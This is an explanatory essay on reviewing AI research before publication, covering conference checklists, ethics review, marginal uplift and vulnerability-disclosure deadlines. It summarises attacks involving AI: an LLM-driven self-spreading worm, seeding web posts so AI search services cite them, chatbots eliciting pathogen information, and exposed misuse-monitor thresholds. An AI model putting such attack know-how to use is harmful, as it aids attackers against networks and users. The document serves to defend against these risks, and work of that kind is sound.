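# Pre-publication review of AI research: attack details, open vulnerabilities, held-out tests, personal data and national security

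## What is pre-publication review of AI research, and what should it prevent?

Pre-publication review of AI research, or publication review for short, checks whether a research output contains details that would cause harm once public. The output may be a paper, a dataset, a code repository or a report on how an AI system behaved under test. The reviewer assumes that the findings are true. Spreading true information can still cause harm, and this risk is usually called an information hazard, a term coined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

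Most AI papers carry little such risk. A better way of fitting curves to public data, for example, would not help a criminal. The hard cases come mainly from dual-use research, whose results can be used both to protect and to harm. A paper that explains how to make a chatbot ignore its safety training helps the company that must fix the flaw, but also gives attackers instructions for exploiting it. Much AI safety research is dual-use because researchers usually show that a safeguard (a measure that prevents or detects misuse or misbehaviour of an AI system) is weak by breaking it.

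A full review consists of five checks. The examples here are invented.

- Would a detail help an attacker do more than the material already available allows? A study of whether chatbots help amateurs make poisons prints, in full, the one answer that corrected a volunteer's mistake.
- Does the work expose a vulnerability that nobody has fixed, or the workings of a defence in use? A chart shows the exact score at which a company's misuse monitor raises an alarm.
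- Does it spoil a held-out evaluation, a test whose tasks and answers the testers keep from the systems to be tested and from their developers? A screenshot meant to show the layout of such a test also shows one task and its solution.
- Does it expose personal data? A set of chat logs contains no names, but one user mentions her village, her employer and a rare illness.
- Does it harm national security? A defence ministry pays for an evaluation, and the published task list shows which weapons the ministry worries about.

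These need different people. A security engineer who would spot the alarm score at once may read straight past the village and the illness.

### Peer review, ethics approval and model release

Peer reviewers judge whether the work is correct and worth publishing, and they have little time even for that. Riehl, Marin and colleagues (2026), in *ARA*, argue that checking whether a study could be repeated takes more effort than volunteer reviewers can realistically give. Their remedy is a system built on language models that grades each part of a paper's experiment from 1 (missing information) to 4 (enough detail to rebuild that part independently). A peer reviewer wants to see a 4, but a publication reviewer has reason to worry about that grade if the experiment is an attack on a product in use. Peer review can therefore make a paper more dangerous by pushing authors to add detail.

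The rules of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest meetings in the field, show this tension. Under the Code of Ethics in its *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026), authors must supply enough information for others to reproduce their results. The same list of measures includes putting safeguards around models with a high risk of misuse, and following the system owner's disclosure procedure when a paper exposes a security vulnerability. The code has no rule for cases where full reproducibility and safe release conflict.

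Ethics approval comes much earlier than pre-publication review and settles whether a study may go ahead. A university's institutional review board considers participants' consent, their pay and the risks to them. Under the US federal rules on human-subject research, boards should not weigh the long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. A team that attacks a chatbot with its own prompts has no participants, so its study may never go before a board, even though its appendix could cause serious harm. When a board does approve a study, it approves a plan, before the details that matter to a publication reviewer exist.

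A decision to release a model concerns who may use or hold the system itself. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, discusses release alongside publication because a developer can share many things separately: a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), access to it through prompts, the ability to train it further, knowledge of what it can do, and an account of how it was built. Developers can publish the last two in a paper without releasing the weights. Wasil and colleagues give the example of the 2022 Chinchilla paper, which explained how to balance a language model's size against the amount of its training data and may have increased the number of groups able to build powerful models. A company can also release a model to everyone but withhold the attack prompts that its testers wrote.

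### Why the check comes before release

An author cannot fully withdraw a file once it is public, because readers download it, other programmers clone the repository, and web archives and mirror sites keep copies. The large preprint servers keep a paper's earlier versions available after the author posts a corrected one. Crawlers also collect these pages as training text for AI models, and a model that has learned a passage may reproduce it for someone who never opened the paper. To undo this, every developer that collected the text would have to remove it from its data and retrain its models, and the author cannot make them do so.

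Wasil and colleagues conclude from this that an author who withholds a result can still release it next month, while an author who has released it cannot take it back, and visibly trying to hide it may make things worse. The argument is sound but incomplete, because outside researchers who might have found the flaw or built a defence lose that month. A withheld result also stays withheld only until another group finds and publishes it. The irreversibility of publication is therefore a strong reason to check a result first, but a much weaker reason never to publish it.

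The review has to cover everything the authors release, and the main text is often the smallest part, perhaps a tenth of the whole. NeurIPS limits the main text to nine pages but doesn't limit appendices, so prompts, worked examples and experimental settings collect there. Authors may also submit code and data in a separate archive of up to 100 megabytes, and NeurIPS expects them to link to this material publicly after acceptance. The code can contain a working attack that the paper only describes, and transcripts of a model's conversations can contain an answer that the authors were careful only to summarise. Screenshots used as figures can show whatever else was on the screen. Some preprint servers also let readers download the source files used to typeset the paper, which include any paragraphs the authors commented out instead of deleting.

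AI researchers took this concern from fields that had faced it earlier. In biology, the best-known dispute was over the H5N1 bird-flu papers of 2011–2012. Computer security researchers had by then spent years developing coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a vulnerability first tells the party able to fix it and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. In a widely read 2018 report on the malicious use of AI, Miles Brundage and colleagues urged AI researchers to take dual use seriously and to borrow from fields with mature methods. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and NeurIPS introduced its paper checklist in 2021 and its Code of Ethics in 2023. Wasil and colleagues, who surveyed biology, cybersecurity and nuclear technology for lessons, describe the norms in those fields as still imperfect and limited.

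### Where reviews take place

Authors are the first to review their own paper, and for much academic work they are the only ones who do so before it goes online. They know the material best but also have the most to gain from publishing it. Universities add little at this stage because they rely mostly on ethics boards, which review the research plan rather than the manuscript.

Companies have more control over what their staff publish. Wasil and colleagues recommend that AI developers set up review boards drawn from their safety and security teams, and that staff complete a questionnaire on catastrophic risks before any decision to publish or share a model. They also note that Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely published work on AI capabilities because it did not want to speed up progress, which is a motive outside the five checks. Companies can also withhold such work for commercial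 reasons, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which motive is behind the decision.

Government institutes that test AI systems may handle classified or commercially confidential material, so officials are involved in deciding what to publish. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its AI systems or safety practices. The evaluator's report may contain both the developer's secrets and test tasks the evaluator hopes to reuse, so at least two organisations have an interest in what is removed before release.

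Conferences come last in the sequence. They reach the most authors and publish their rules, so they are the easiest place to see how a check works in practice.

### The NeurIPS question on safeguards

Every NeurIPS submission must include a completed checklist, and the organisers reject papers that lack one without reading them. In question 11 of 16, authors state whether their paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as pretrained language models, image generators or datasets scraped from the web. They answer yes, no or N/A and may add a sentence or two of justification.

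NeurIPS authors assess their own papers against a checklist. In the guidelines, NeurIPS tells them that many papers need no safeguards, that effective safeguards are difficult, and that it wants a good-faith effort. Reviewers and ethics reviewers see the answers, and the final version appears with the paper, but a "no" or an "N/A" is generally not grounds for rejection. "N/A" can mean either that the question does not apply or that the information is not available, so a reader cannot tell which is meant without an explanation. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes an experiment at the 2024 conference in which organisers used a language model to help vet papers against the checklist. Only the authors saw the results of the vetting.

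Two papers from 2026 show the usual answer to Question 11, which covers data and models. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) answers "N/A" because it releases only learning curves and fitted formulas from public data, which pose no misuse risk. That seems plainly right. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) also answers "N/A", because it releases no new model or scraped dataset, and this is fine for a paper about creativity tests. But a paper that printed twenty working attacks on a commercial chatbot and released nothing else could truthfully give the same reason, even though an attacker may need only the text.

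Other parts of the checklist fill some of the gap. In question 9, authors confirm that they followed the Code of Ethics, which includes the rule on vulnerability disclosure, but they give a single answer for the whole code. In question 10, on broader impacts, NeurIPS invites them to discuss malicious uses and remedies such as restricting access or publishing defences alongside attacks. The code and the questions on consent and human subjects cover personal data. None of the sixteen questions mentions held-out evaluations or national security by name.

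ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, would publish authors' checklists with their papers. For *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026), Jinnath and Zhao then collected 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers. About 31% of answers in the main track were "N/A", as were 32% in the secondary track, called Findings. Many of these answers are to be expected, because a team that used no human annotators would answer "N/A" to five questions about them. But Jinnath and Zhao also found that 53% of authors did not discuss potential risks of their work. Of those who answered "no" on risks in the main track, 17.1% gave no reason, the highest such rate for any question.

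These numbers are evidence of low effort, but only weak evidence of harm. The 53% includes both papers that ignored a real risk and papers that had none to discuss. Jinnath and Zhao call 44.9% of the main track's justifications for "no" inadequate, but they judge only by length, failing anything of ten words or fewer, however apt, and passing anything longer. They also counted checklists that contradict themselves, for instance by denying that a paper used any dataset and then describing the dataset's documentation. Their abstract puts these at 6%, while their text says 15.5%, or 281 main-track papers. The larger figure is probably right, since 281 out of 1,809 is 15.5%.

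### How many papers reach ethics review

NeurIPS's *Call for Ethics Reviewers* (2026) describes a round of review separate from the checklist, which takes place mainly when someone on the programme committee flags a concern. Ethics reviewers take up to five papers each, comment on risks and suggest changes. The main reviewers and chairs still decide whether to accept a paper, and the committee rejects one on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation.

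Reviewers flag few submissions for ethics review. In 2023 they flagged 502 of 13,321 NeurIPS submissions (3.77%), according to *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2023 Ethics Review Process* (NeurIPS, 2023). The rate was 3.2% in the main track and about 11% in the datasets and benchmarks track. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025, up from 9,467 in 2020, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025). Applying the 2023 main-track rate to the 2025 total gives an estimate of roughly 690 flagged papers, though the rate may have changed since 2023.

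The flags also don't match the five checks closely. The most common concern in the 2023 main track was discrimination and bias, with 122 of 395 flagged papers. Privacy and security together had 91, and a paper could be flagged for more than one concern.

Reviewers also flag the wrong papers. NeurIPS reports that 103 of the 419 main-track papers flagged in 2022 had no apparent ethical issue, although its post the following year gives the number flagged as 362, so the total is uncertain. Reviewers had missed other papers with clear problems, which the organisers found by searching for words such as "surveillance" and "facial recognition". Such a search finds topics that have caused trouble before, but it would probably miss an alarm threshold in a chart. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* describe a similar problem in language processing, where reviewers flag a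 substantial number of papers only because a section is missing or a checklist is badly completed.

Timing limits pre-publication review more than accuracy does. The main ethics review period for NeurIPS 2026 ran from 6 to 20 July, and the conference's template has a setting for authors posting a preprint under their names. NeurIPS can investigate a paper after acceptance and revoke its publication status. But if the authors put the paper online in May, an ethics reviewer who finds an attack that still works in the appendix in July can only ask them to remove it from the next version.

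## How can a reviewer tell whether a detail would help an attacker?

An ethics reviewer who finds a working attack in an appendix still has to decide whether printing it makes any difference. The likely attackers may already have a better method, or may lack the skill to use this one. The appendix may also show defenders what to fix. The reviewer therefore needs to estimate marginal uplift, which is how much a publication adds to what an attacker could already do with available resources, and then weigh it against how much the publication helps defenders.

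Marginal uplift for a single attacker is the chance of success with the publication minus the chance without it. A dull table that shows which of twenty known methods works can have a large uplift, while an alarming recipe that any search engine returns has an uplift close to zero. Reviewers rarely have figures for either chance, but thinking about the difference helps them avoid judging a passage by how frightening it sounds.

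### The offence-defence balance of a publication

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examine whether publishing dual-use research helps attackers or defenders more. This net effect, the offence-defence balance, varies between fields, so they set out the factors that affect it.

How much a detail helps an attacker depends partly on whether they would have discovered it or got it from someone else anyway, and on whether they can understand and apply it. Attackers gain most when they are skilled enough to use the paper but not skilled enough to manage without it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". For a paper on a difficult new way of attacking AI models, a large intelligence agency might be above this zone and a teenager with a laptop below it. If the authors add code that runs with one command, the teenager moves into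 the zone.

How much a detail helps defenders depends on whether an effective defence exists and whether people can deploy it widely at a reasonable cost. Learning about a danger that nobody can counter helps defenders much less, although it may persuade more of them to look for a defence.

Computer security is the usual model for openness, and conditions there favour it. Attackers often find software flaws on their own, so secrecy gives limited protection. The vendor can usually write a patch and send it easily to millions of machines, and publicity puts pressure on a vendor who would rather do nothing. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that disclosing software flaws often favours defence, but they object that people debating AI took this conclusion from computer security. They hold that nobody can assume it applies to AI research.

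Some AI papers describe a general capability, such as writing convincing false messages, rather than a flaw in one product. Such messages exploit people's trust in what they read, which no company can patch. Other AI papers describe flaws that a company can fix, as with older kinds of security research. If a hosted chatbot has a faulty filter, the company can change it on its own servers, which is quicker than waiting for customers to install an update. So a reviewer has to check for each paper whether a fix is possible and who would make it.

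Shevlane and Dafoe leave out the argument that another researcher will soon publish the result anyway. They are asking what the research community as a whole should do, and that argument would excuse every author in it. Independent discovery by attackers outside science does count. They also recommend judging strands of research rather than single papers. Ten papers may each add one small step to a harmful method, and a reviewer who looks at them one at a time could pass them all, because the authors can truthfully say of each later paper that the earlier steps are already public.

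### Five questions about a risky detail

A reviewer can turn these factors into five questions and ask them of each detail that looks risky.

1. **Who is the attacker?** "Bad actors" is too vague to be of use. "A criminal group that can run published code but can't write its own" is specific enough to reason about.
2. **Which step is hard for them?** Most harmful projects have several steps, and the one where this attacker would get stuck may not be the one the paper is about.
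3. **Does this detail remove that step?** A summary seldom does. Working code, exact prompts and advice on fixing errors are more likely to.
4. **What is already public?** The facts may be available but scattered, or mixed with many false claims. A paper that collects them or tests them adds something even if every fact in it is old.
5. **Do defenders need the same detail?** The reviewer should be able to name a defender and what that defender would do with it, and should ask whether the authors could send it privately.

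In the invented poison study from the list of five checks, the authors want to print the chatbot's correction in full. The attacker is an amateur with no training in chemistry who would struggle to work out what went wrong, and the correction tells them. The chemistry is in textbooks, but the amateur wouldn't know where to look. The company that runs the chatbot needs the exact text to change its model's behaviour, while other readers only need to know that the chatbot corrected an error. The authors can send the text to the company and print a one-line description. If the chatbot had only repeated the opening of an encyclopedia entry, there would be little reason to remove its answer.

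### Plausibility, performance and observed use

A reviewer's answers to these questions are only as reliable as the evidence for them. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sorts evidence about the malicious use of AI systems into three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use.

At the plausibility stage, testers check whether a system can do the harmful thing at all. One success shows that it can, but a failure doesn't rule it out, because a better prompt or some extra software might have worked. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem.

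Performance concerns how well and how reliably the system does the harmful thing, at what cost, and compared with what. It includes marginal uplift. Goldstein and Sastry describe a 2023 exercise in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a chatbot to suggest four possible pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. The exercise drew attention from policymakers and the press, but it didn't compare the chatbot with a search engine, so it showed plausibility but didn't measure uplift. Later studies that made a comparison had less clear-cut results.

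Evidence of observed misuse comes from companies that monitor their own systems, journalists and incident databases. It shows who misuses a system, for what and how often. People who misuse AI try to hide it, so a lack of reported cases is weak evidence that no misuse is happening.

The framework concerns AI systems, but a reviewer can also apply it to details in a paper, with one adjustment. Nobody can yet have observed attackers using an unpublished detail, so the reviewer has to check whether attackers use similar methods. This matters when authors defend publication by saying that the threat already exists, because that is a claim about observed use, which a laboratory demonstration can't establish.

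### Two publication decisions from 2026

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype worm (malware that copies itself from machine to machine) that uses a freely downloadable language model to work out how to attack each target. In 15 seven-day runs on an isolated test network of 33 machines, the worm gained elevated access to an average of 23.1 machines.

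The researchers discuss dual use before the introduction, and some of the decisions they report there were made well before they wrote the paper. They chose not to give the worm any means of hiding itself, because they didn't need concealment to show that the threat was credible. This is a more dependable precaution than redaction, since nobody can leak a feature that the team never built.

For the public version, Guan and colleagues removed the design of the worm's reasoning process, the tools it could use, and incidental details such as machine names. On the project's web page, they say they also withheld the name of the language model and will not release the code publicly. Before publishing, they consulted several university offices and informed Canadian government bodies, including those for security and defence. They plan to open the test environment to everyone and are working with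 the University of Toronto on a process for vetting researchers who ask for the implementation. The preprint came out while the paper was still under peer review.

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, studied ten AI search services, which answer questions by summarising and citing web pages. They measured which websites the services cite, how easily a new user can post on those sites, and whether such posts then reach the answers. Within seven days, eight of the ten services cited the team's posts about one concept it had invented.

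Liu and colleagues concede that manipulators could use their method. They defend publishing by arguing that companies already sell this kind of manipulation and that the measurements are likely to be more useful to defenders than to manipulators. They add that without the measurements, researchers, developers and policymakers couldn't judge how serious the problem is. They withhold their templates for generating posts and other tools that would directly make misuse easier.

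| | Worm paper: Guan and colleagues | AI-search paper: Liu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published | Overall results, general design, possible defences | Which sites the services cite, how easy it is to post there, effects on answers |
| Held back | Code, reasoning design, tools, name of the model | Templates for generating posts, other operational tools |
| Told directly | University offices, Canadian government bodies | All ten AI search services |
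| May release later | Test environment to everyone, implementation to vetted researchers | Aggregate measurements and non-operational materials, after review |

The worm team mostly redacted the right details. Guan and colleagues conclude that the software around the language model limits such a system more than the model itself does. On their evidence, building that software is the hard step, and they withheld it. The case for hiding the model's name is weaker, because a capable attacker could try the leading small models one after another, and hiding the name makes the result harder for outside researchers to check.

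Readers can still check some claims in a redacted paper. Guan and colleagues state that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but the average they report, 23.1 of 33 machines, is 70%. The 73.8% figure matches 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of vulnerabilities the worm identified. This possible mistake changes little, and readers could find it only because the team published the averages.

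They also report that the worm exploited three vulnerabilities made public after its model's training ended, by reading the public notices about them. If AI systems can fill in routine steps like this, leaving one out of a paper slows an attacker less than it once did. Reviewers should probably worry less about details that any competent programmer could work out and more about the few ideas that took the research team months.

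### Does the threat already exist?

"The threat already exists" is a good reason to publish a detail if the attackers who would gain from the detail already have it. Authors often have evidence only that the threat exists in general.

On their web page, Guan and colleagues write that similar research is probably under way elsewhere, including among criminals and state hackers, and that keeping quiet would be unethical. They cite no examples of such research. In the paper, they state that nobody had previously demonstrated a worm that combines AI-generated reasoning, self-replication and stolen computing power. Both statements may be true, since criminals don't publish their work. But the more novel the result is, the harder it is to argue that publishing it doesn't help attackers.

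Outside experts differ on how close attackers are to having such a worm. In TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*, Mike Wilkes, security chief at Aikido Security, said it was safe to presume that some attacker had started building such tools, though he was inferring this from the existence of the research and did not describe a sighting. Trevor Horwitz, security chief at TrustNet, pointed out that real company networks are messier than a laboratory and thought it far from certain that a similar worm would appear soon. The prototype also had clear limits. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026) reported that only 44% of individual attempts to exploit a machine succeeded. Under the three-stage framework, these reports provide laboratory evidence of performance but no evidence of observed use.

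Even after a confirmed case, a reviewer would not know which attackers have the method. If one state had built such a worm, publishing the design would not help that state but might help a criminal group a great deal.

Liu and colleagues' study of AI search has better evidence. They surveyed 13 companies that offer to raise a client's visibility in AI answers, though they class two as only loosely part of the trade. All 13 advertised content production, and six offered to post across several platforms. The team then paid one vendor $14 to promote an invented research topic. The vendor delivered 13 public posts within 28 minutes, and within another hour one AI search service had cited one of them. The team does not derive a success rate from this single purchase, but it shows that the service is for sale and has worked at least once.

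However, the paper may contain information that the vendors lack, because Liu and colleagues compared ten services under controlled conditions and the vendors may never have done so. A vendor could use the results to learn which of its own methods are worth the money. The existence of the trade is a good reason to reveal it, but a reviewer would still need a separate reason for printing the names of the sites that work best.

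### Do defenders need the detail more?

Most defenders against an AI-driven worm don't need to know how to build one. Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks into zones, checking every access request and installing patches faster, all of which security teams can do without seeing the worm's design. They also list traces that the prototype leaves, but warn that a real attacker could hide them. Specialists who want to build and test detectors would benefit from the implementation, and vetted access is meant for them.

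Raising the alarm doesn't require publishing the worm's design either. Nicolas Papernot, who supervised the project, said in Engadget's *Researchers show how AI-powered worms could wreak havoc on the internet* that sharing the findings was a first step towards getting researchers, industry and policymakers to act. The published results are enough for that. The team's argument about defenders therefore supports publishing the results and is consistent with withholding the design.

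In the AI-search paper, the ten search services are the defenders with the most direct control, and all ten received private reports. These companies already know which sites their products cite, but they were less likely to know how easily a newcomer can post on those sites or how quickly such posts appear in answers. Liu and colleagues report that six of the ten acknowledged the reports and indicated that they would consider the findings in future work. These responses did not amount to a promise to change anything, so publication may add useful pressure. It also reaches the websites that host the posts, which control a different part of the problem.

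The claim that the measurements help defenders more is plausible, because manipulators can already buy the know-how, but nobody has shown it. Its weak point is the defence. On Shevlane and Dafoe's account, knowledge favours defenders only if they can use it. Liu and colleagues describe their suggestions as untested, and they don't know how many manipulated posts a detector would catch or how many honest ones it would flag.

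Withholding the general findings would leave researchers and policymakers without evidence, which is a strong reason to publish them. A legislator deciding whether to act needs to know that eight of ten services cited an invented concept, but doesn't need a guide to particular websites. Publishing this paper looks justified overall. A strict reviewer might still have asked the team to give the site-level results most useful to an attacker only to the companies concerned, though that would make them harder for other researchers to check.

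### What uplift studies can tell a reviewer

An uplift study tries to measure marginal uplift directly by giving one group a tool, withholding it from a similar group, and comparing how well the two perform a task. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public study of this kind in a physical laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

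The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group with the internet alone. The difference was not statistically significant.

The study cannot rule out that the models helped, because so few people succeeded that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. On the main measure, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a large reduction or a large increase. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

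In an analysis devised after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that language models made success on the core tasks 1.32 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. The success rate with the internet alone was 6.6%, so the estimate amounts to about two extra successes for every hundred novices, with a range from two fewer to nine more. For a typical single task of this kind, they estimated that language models made success 1.42 times as likely.

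A reviewer can learn which steps are hard from where people got stuck. Hong and colleagues expected growing cells to be difficult, because people normally learn it beside an experienced colleague. But 55.3% of people who had only the internet managed it, while other tasks proved much harder than planned. Even specialists can misjudge which step is hard, so a reviewer who relies on one expert's opinion may restrict the wrong details.

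Both groups also named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. This suggests written detail helps less when the hard step is done by hand. The result doesn't apply to computer attacks, where the published text may be the working attack.

The trial doesn't show how much current AI systems would help a novice, because it tested models that are now more than a year old. It also didn't test skilled attackers or require participants to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate. They measured the effect of access to whole AI systems, which may differ a lot from the effect of one page in a paper. Nobody could run such a trial for every doubtful appendix, because this one took eight weeks, four times as long as the main ethics review period at NeurIPS 2026.

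Hong and colleagues relied on expert judgement for their own paper. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the paper and authorised its publication. Two of the study's funders, including the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the board.

### Can reviewers forecast misuse at all?

The trial also supports the general objection that nobody can forecast misuse well enough to justify withholding research. When Hong and colleagues planned the study, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group would complete the core tasks. A separate panel of subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) forecast 12.0% and 27.0%. The actual rates were far lower, at 6.6% and 5.2%. Both sets of predictions also included a large benefit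 from AI, which the trial did not find on its main measure.

Security analysts have made similar mistakes. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s US government analysts feared that publishing encryption source code would let the Soviet Union break into American networks. The threat that emerged instead was criminals using encryption to hide from the police.

Experts also underestimate threats, so reviewers can't assume that every fear is exaggerated. Several evaluations had found small, freely available language models too weak for serious cyberattacks, but Guan and colleagues then built a worm around one.

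The objection is a strong argument against suppressing a whole paper because of a speculative chain of events, but a much weaker one against removing a detail. To decide whether to remove a detail, a reviewer only has to compare the paper with and without it, not predict whether an attack will happen. The machine names that the worm team removed were of no use to readers, so even a tiny benefit to attackers was reason enough to take them out. If a detail is essential to the science and its use to attackers is doubtful, the authors should normally publish it.

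Forecasts matter most for details that are valuable to both attackers and defenders, such as the worm's reasoning design. Reviewers will sometimes misjudge these details, and a mistake does less harm if vetted researchers can still get the material. It helps to consult someone who has carried out the difficult step. It also helps to write down the expected attacker and use, because colleagues can't check a note that says only "possible misuse". The analysts of the 1980s were wrong about both the attacker and the use, but their fear was specific enough for others to see later that it was mistaken.

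## When can a paper describe an unfixed vulnerability or a system's defences?

Unlike most risky details, an unfixed vulnerability can usually be made harmless. An attack on a faulty filter stops working once the company repairs the filter, while a recipe for a poison keeps working. The reviewer therefore mainly decides when the details can be published and how much the paper can say before then. Defences are harder to judge, because no repair makes it safe to publish the settings of an alarm that is still in use.

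### How coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated disclosure has five steps:

1. The researcher finds a flaw and confirms that it is real, usually by reproducing it on a test copy of the system.
2. The researcher reports it privately to whoever can fix it. That may be a company or the maintainers of an open-source project, who are often volunteers. A good report covers the affected versions, the likely harm and the steps that reproduce the flaw.
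3. The two sides agree a publication date, or the researcher sets one.
4. The vendor writes a fix and users install it.
5. The researcher publishes the details.

A fix can take months to reach people's devices after it is written. For example, a chip maker may finish a patch long before the phone manufacturers that use the chip include it in their own updates (Willis, 2025). Willis, writing for Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, counts a flaw as fixed only when the user has downloaded and installed the update.

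Researchers can share some information about a flaw before it is fixed. In July 2025 Willis announced a trial in which Project Zero would publish the vendor's name, the product, the report date and the deadline within about a week of reporting each flaw. The team would withhold technical details, demonstration code and anything else likely to help someone find the flaw.

Researchers can divide the material in an AI paper in the same way. "We reported a flaw in this product's login system on 3 March" warns users but gives an attacker little help, because everyone assumes that complex software has flaws. Naming the function that contains the flaw would save the attacker most of the search. Even the short statement is probably less safe than it was in 2025, since an attacker can now have an AI system search the named product for the flaw.

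### Deadlines at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI

From 2021, Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and waited another 30 days for users to install the patch if the vendor met that deadline. It ended this rule in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). The team now ordinarily publishes technical details 90 days after reporting a flaw, and it will shorten this period twice.

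Anthropic announced shorter deadlines three days after Google did. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out these deadlines, which apply to flaws that Claude models find in other people's software. OpenAI has no deadline.

| | Deadline if no fix appears | If a fix appears earlier | Extra time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | Details still wait for the deadline | None, apart from rare exceptions for hardware |
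| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | 90 days | Full details about 45 days after the patch | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress |
| Anthropic, reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest | Full details about 30 days after the patch | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress |
| OpenAI | None | Usually waits for the vendor's consent | Open-ended |

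Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), the company reports flaws privately and usually publishes them only with the vendor's explicit permission. It may publish without permission if attackers are already using the flaw, if the vendor is unreachable or hasn't acted diligently, or if the law requires it. It may also do so when it considers disclosure essential to protect itself, its users or the public interest. That last ground is so broad that a vendor can't predict when OpenAI would use it.

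Google and Anthropic disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect when it is disclosed. Google's Project Zero ignores severity when setting dates, because severity changes the damage a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. But the expected harm from keeping a flaw secret is the chance that attackers find it multiplied by the damage they can then do, so severity should still matter. It is a reason both for and against publishing early, because a severe flaw is more dangerous to leave unfixed and also more dangerous to publish before the fix.

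The Zero Day Initiative, run by the security company Trend Micro, buys flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors. According to TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022), it normally gave vendors 120 days before disclosure. It cut this to between 30 and 90 days when someone had found a way round an earlier patch, because it wanted vendors to get patches right the first time.

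### The case for and against a fixed deadline

The best argument for disclosure deadlines is the experience of researchers who worked without them. Google Project Zero (2019, updated July 2025) says its researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors choose the disclosure date. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Under the 90-day rule, vendors had fixed 95.5% of flaws within the deadline, including any extension, by July 2025. Only 95 of 2,131 flaws had become public without a fix. These are the team's own figures, and there is no comparison group. Vendors may have become faster for other reasons, but the deadline very likely had some effect.

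Project Zero earlier argued that publishing an unfixed flaw did little to help attackers in the short term. Very few flaws reached the deadline unfixed, and a typical report described only one part of an attack. An attacker skilled enough to build the rest could usually have found another flaw, and a patch tended to follow soon after the missed deadline.

AI has weakened that answer, because building the rest now takes less skill and time. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes tests by Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare. He took a published patch for the web framework React, worked out what it fixed with a language model's help, and had a working attack in half an hour, which used to take experienced specialists days.

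Project Zero now argues instead that attackers are likely to find the flaw on their own, so keeping it secret protects users for less time. When Anand reported a serious flaw in an online shop, the vendor told him he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. If ten honest people had already found it, some dishonest ones probably had too. His cases are anecdotes and don't give a rate of rediscovery, but Anthropic also reports that the rate is rising. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes Anthropic as no longer believing that a flaw will stay private for 90 days.

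AI strengthens the case for a short deadline, because others will find the flaw sooner, but it also makes enforcing one riskier, because a published flaw is easier to exploit. Which effect is larger depends on how many flaws are still unfixed at the deadline. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 Project Zero flaws within 90 days and another 238 during a 14-day grace period, leaving 60 unfixed. Project Zero has now abolished the grace period. If vendors had taken exactly as long without it, 298 flaws (15.5%) would have become public before a fix, compared with 3.1%. Vendors would probably have fixed some of these flaws sooner had they not been expecting the extra days, but a 30-day deadline will be much harder to meet.

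Vendors told Project Zero that a harsh deadline could push them to fix the vulnerabilities it reports before more serious ones reported by others. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* also reports their warning that some vendors might stop trying. In ITPro's article, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted that software maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up".

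When OpenAI first adopted its disclosure policy, it expected its models to find more flaws, and more complex ones, which might take more time and closer cooperation to fix (*Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, 2025). This is a good argument for giving maintainers longer or sending them fewer reports at once, but a weaker one for setting no disclosure date, because a vendor with no date can put off even an easy fix.

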